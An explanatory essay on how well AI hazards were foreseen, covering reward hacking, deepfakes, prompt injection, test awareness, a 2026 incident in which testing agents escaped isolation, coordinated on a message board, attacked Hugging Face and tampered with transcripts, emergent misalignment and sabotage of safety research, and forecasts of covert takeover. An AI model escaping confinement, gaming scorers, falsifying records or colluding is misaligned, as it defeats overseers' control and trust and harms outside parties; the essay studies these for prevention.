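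Hindsight distorts the scoring, as it does when courts judge negligence. The best protection is to use only what people wrote before the event, or a record of what informed people expected. The eight cases below all became prominent and leave out many warnings that came to nothing, so they can't show how often warnings come true. The dates are those of well-known early statements, and someone obscure may have made the same point earlier.

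| Hazard | Early clear statement | First real events | Match | Action before serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 1960 | A boat-racing program in 2016, and older cases | Close | Years of research, partial fixes |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2018 | Celebrity videos in 2017; school cases by 2023 | Close | Little |
| Emotional attachment to chatbots | 1976 | Users of a 1960s program; lawsuits over deaths from 2024 | Close | Little |
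| Prompt injection | 2022, but known in other software since the 1990s | A hijacked Twitter bot in 2022 | Partial | Filters and tests, no complete fix |
| Models that notice tests | 2014 | A chatbot's remark in 2024 | Partial | Developers began to measure it |
| Agents that enter outside systems | 2014 | The Hugging Face attack in 2026 | Partial | Isolation and alarms, which failed |
| Emergent misalignment | None known | A laboratory experiment in 2025 | None | None |
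| AI disinformation in the 2024 elections | 2018 | A fake recording in Slovakia in 2023 | Close in form, smaller in measured effect | Company pledges, a ban on cloned voices in US robocalls |

### Reward hacking, sexual deepfakes and attachment

Reward hacking means that a system scores well without doing the task as its designers intended. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they can't easily stop had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gave the more specific example of a cleaning robot that might switch off its camera if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. Later that year OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets for points, without finishing the race.

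Developers took reward hacking seriously but still haven't solved it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that the problem exists in all of today's most advanced language models.

The earliest prominent warnings about sexual deepfakes came after the first cases. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in 2018 that people would use the technique to exploit and humiliate others. In 2019 the company Deeptrace estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornography made without consent. The hazard counts as foreseen only because it took several more years to reach ordinary schools. In autumn 2023, girls at schools in Spain and New Jersey discovered that boys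 had used apps to make fake nude pictures of them. The United States had no federal law requiring platforms to remove such images until 2025.

Attachment to chatbots has the longest gap between warning and response. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. In a 1976 book, he described how quickly ordinary people formed delusions about such a simple program. DeepMind's researchers included unsafe reliance on humanlike chatbots in their 2021 list of risks, but OpenAI did not make emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests until late 2025.

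Researchers found one variant of this harm, grief over a withdrawn chatbot, on Reddit but in no expert taxonomy. Even that variant had a precedent, two and a half years before OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. In February 2023 the maker of Replika, a companion app, removed the app's erotic role-play. Users wrote that they had lost a partner, and the moderators of their forum posted suicide helplines.

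### Prompt injection and models that notice tests

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system treats an outsider's text as an instruction. DeepMind's 2021 list of harms had no category for attacks on the model itself, but web programmers had known of a similar attack since the 1990s, when attackers began typing database commands into web forms. In September 2022, people hijacked a Twitter bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 by tweeting at it to ignore its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named the flaw after the database attack. A web security specialist could probably have predicted it if an AI developer had asked, so it is a good example of an unknown known.

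Companies later named the hazard themselves and were still harmed by it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta, whose annual report to investors in January 2026 listed prompt injection among the risks of its AI tools. Less than three months later, in April, hackers persuaded the company's support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them reset the passwords. They took over accounts that included the Obama White House's old one, and put some up for sale. The report had described this type of attack in general terms for investors, without directing engineers to check what a support chatbot was allowed to change.

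The idea that an AI system might notice it is being tested predates the systems that do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI could behave well while weak and confined, then change once it was strong enough to resist correction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, covers this "treacherous turn" and also treats situational awareness as a dangerous capability in its own right.

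The first well-known case differed from Bostrom's scenario, in which the system would have kept quiet. In March 2024 an Anthropic employee reported that Claude 3 Opus, asked to find a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents, had added that the sentence might be there to test its attention. Suspicion is easier to detect when a model states it, but in either case testers can't assume that the model behaves the same way when nothing suggests a test.

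### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The models were working under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

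The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The tasks were also part of the cause. OpenAI says that none of its models had solved 198 of them, which made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded similar shortcuts, such as copying a hidden program that the agent was supposed to recreate.

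Researchers had described much of this years earlier. Bostrom had discussed AI systems that escape confinement, and reward hacking was well known in the field. OpenAI's documentation for its o1 model, published in September 2024, describes a small precedent. In a hacking test, the target program had failed to start, which made the task impossible as intended. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, launched its own copy of the target and read the answer from it. It had gone outside the intended limits to complete an impossible task 22 months before the attack on Hugging Face.

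The surprise was that the agents cooperated. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had expected that a few agents had broken out separately and that they wanted the answers. She hadn't expected a message board, agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, or serious attempts to tamper with transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated showed a different command from the one the agent had run, though only on a small scale. Cotra wrote the list after she knew the facts, so it depends on her memory. But she had come third out of 421 people in a forecasting contest on AI progress in 2025, so most other people were probably wrong too.

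People inside OpenAI had more to go on. Its technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a blocked task tried to reach the internet through a shared software service and failed | OpenAI reports none at the time |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the same service | A team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
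| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents found another way out and broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |

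Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board. Hindsight is a fair excuse for May, when one agent's failed attempt among a great many agents would have been easy to ignore, but a poor one for July, when OpenAI knew that its own agents had taken over a piece of its infrastructure. The company closed the routes they had used, but two days later the agents still had the unsolved tasks that had given them a reason to look for a route.

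METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, excluded the earlier incidents and relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts, though they call these agents often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, an investigation that could take weeks or months.

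### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had given GPT-4o extra training on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and the effect mostly disappeared if the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class.

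In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says he knows of no earlier theory that predicted this result. Before publication, his team also ran what he calls "a little survey" asking people to predict the result, and they didn't expect it. The interview gives no numbers, so we can't tell how surprised they were or how many of them were experts. The survey is still better evidence of surprise than exists for any other case here, because the respondents made their predictions without knowing the result.

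Evans describes a follow-up in which the effect also appeared in fairly realistic training. Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, and the model became misaligned in ways unrelated to code. When researchers used it to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

Later research has made it less clear what the surprise was. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports an experiment with harmless training data about aesthetic or scatological preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of the model's coherent answers (54 of 918) met the usual definition of misalignment. After training on scatological ones, 4.5% did. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. These rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that malicious examples aren't necessary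 to cause misalignment.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples at first seemed to fix the misaligned models almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. The effect is also hard to measure reliably, because the rate of misalignment changes with the judge, the threshold and the questions, and a low overall rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

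How surprising the result was therefore depends on its cause. Evans's explanation is that training changes the personality of the assistant the model plays, and that a generally malicious assistant fits the examples more naturally than one who is malicious only about Python. As far as he knows, nobody predicted that. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. If that is right, the hazard was partly foreseen, because Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. A developer who acted on that finding would have repeated all the safety tests after any extra training, and might have found the stranger result.

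### Disinformation in the 2024 elections

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 researchers, warned of realistic fake recordings and automated, personalised propaganda. Early cases matched these warnings well. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. That month the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years.

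The effects researchers could measure were much smaller than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-made content had measurably changed the results of the elections it studied. Meta reported that such content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

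Critics dispute the conclusion that the fears were exaggerated. Researchers have little data on how individual messages affect votes, so they could easily miss a real effect, especially from recordings that people share privately. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists, found AI use in about 80% of the competitive elections of 2024. Precautions may also have limited the harm. Twenty technology companies had promised to act against deceptive election content, and American regulators banned cloned voices in robocalls within weeks of the New Hampshire case. It is reasonable to conclude that the effects in 2024 were smaller than feared, but this is little evidence about elections in which campaigns use better models.

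### What companies disclosed before 1,901 incidents

Eight cases are too few to show how often companies anticipate problems. Allmendinger and colleagues made a much larger comparison in November 2026. American securities law requires listed companies to describe in their filings the risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the three main databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. They sorted both into the MIT Repository's 24 subdomains. For 1,901 incidents, they had a company's filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

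| Risk type disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies never disclosed the risk type of half the incidents, and for 55% they hadn't disclosed it before the incident. They had warned in advance of 62% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but of only 1% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. To check whether these results simply reflected large companies listing more risks, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. With shuffled types, the figure for harms to society would have been 29%, so chance doesn't explain the 1%.

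Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, did most of the coding. It agreed closely with a human coder, with a kappa of 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings. Two other models checked parts of the work, but they were also Claude models and might share its mistakes, so the comparisons with the human coder are more persuasive.

Matching warnings to incidents by risk type is generous to the companies. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning for Bing Chat's false answers. In a check of 94 incidents whose risk types companies had disclosed both before and after the incident, the matching passage described the right kind of harm in 89, but nearly half of those 89 passages referred only to the company's AI in general. Looser matching makes even more hazards seem to have been foreseen. The share of incidents with no disclosure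 falls from 50% to 42% if a warning anywhere in the same one of the seven MIT domains counts, and to 26% if any mention of AI harm counts.

The filings are also an imperfect record of what companies knew. A company has no duty to mention a harm it foresees to the public unless the harm matters to investors, and some companies may have copied a standard sentence about AI without foreseeing anything. Companies' own experience seems to have had little influence on what they wrote. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Most of the 972 came after the release of ChatGPT, when AI risk became a general topic. The comparison also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and the incident databases are biased towards events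 that reached the news.

### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Many hazards depend on what AI can do, so a team that forecasts capabilities wrongly can be unprepared for a hazard it has already listed. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports on a contest that Steinhardt's research group started in August 2021. Professional forecasters, paid for accuracy, predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks. Their largest error was on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best score was 6.9% when the contest started, and they expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%.

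This was partly luck, because the 50.3% result appeared on the day the forecasts closed. But a group that Steinhardt chose for its good record and paid separately had put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, then four years away. Progress on a test of resistance to deliberately altered images was somewhat slower than forecast. It is bad for safety planning when abilities arrive earlier than expected and protection against attack arrives later.

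Forecasters can learn from such a miss. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reports that the 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his predictions for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

More recent errors go in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 421 forecasts from the contest in which Cotra came third. The table puts some of its results beside those from 2022:

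| Question | Median or combined forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
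| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Most of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040, so they were hardly sceptics about AI, yet they underestimated its hacking skill and revenue. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thinks they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. They overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

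Cotra scored her own predictions for 2026 too, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By early March, her January forecast of the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked clearly too conservative. She also thought her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed, but when she looked more closely she found the case ambiguous, even though the prediction had sounded precise.

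### Useful warnings and why people didn't use them

In most of the eight cases, the most useful warning was a small real example seen by someone close to the system: the secretary typing to ELIZA, the boat that went in circles, the hijacked Twitter bot, the model that restarted its broken target. Theory had often supplied the general idea decades earlier. It gave researchers a reason to look but rarely described what form the hazard would take or when it would appear. Experience in another field could have shown what form prompt injection would take. An experiment revealed emergent misalignment before it was known to have harmed anyone outside a laboratory.

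Numerical forecasts were most useful for judging how strong a safeguard needs to be. A test environment designed in early 2025 for models with the median forecast's hacking skill would have been too weak by December. Cotra's latest warning is specific enough to check. She wrote in August 2026 that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting operation inside an AI company. She also suggested that this could lead to a takeover of the company and eventually of governments, but that suggestion has no date and is much harder to test.

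Small examples of a hazard are easy to dismiss because there are so many of them and most never lead to anything serious. Reward hacks turn up so often in training that fixing another one seems routine. The person who notices a problem may also lack the authority to stop anything, or may have only an impression that something is wrong when the test results are good, as OpenAI's expert testers did before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

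Some of the other delays had financial causes. The girls in the fake pictures weren't customers of the apps used to make the images, so their distress cost the app makers nothing until police or legislators took an interest. Emotional attachment can be profitable, because attached users often keep their subscriptions. Allmendinger and colleagues make a similar argument about securities filings, which mostly cover harms that cost the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. They suggest that public authorities use fines to make companies pay for harms to other people too.

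The tutoring company can guard against some of this with little effort. It could write predictions in its risk register that might turn out wrong, such as "before Easter, at least one pupil will ask the tutor to keep a secret from a parent", and check them on the date. It could authorise a teacher to switch off the memory feature without asking the head of product. And when engineers have closed three similar odd reports as harmless, someone else should read all three together.
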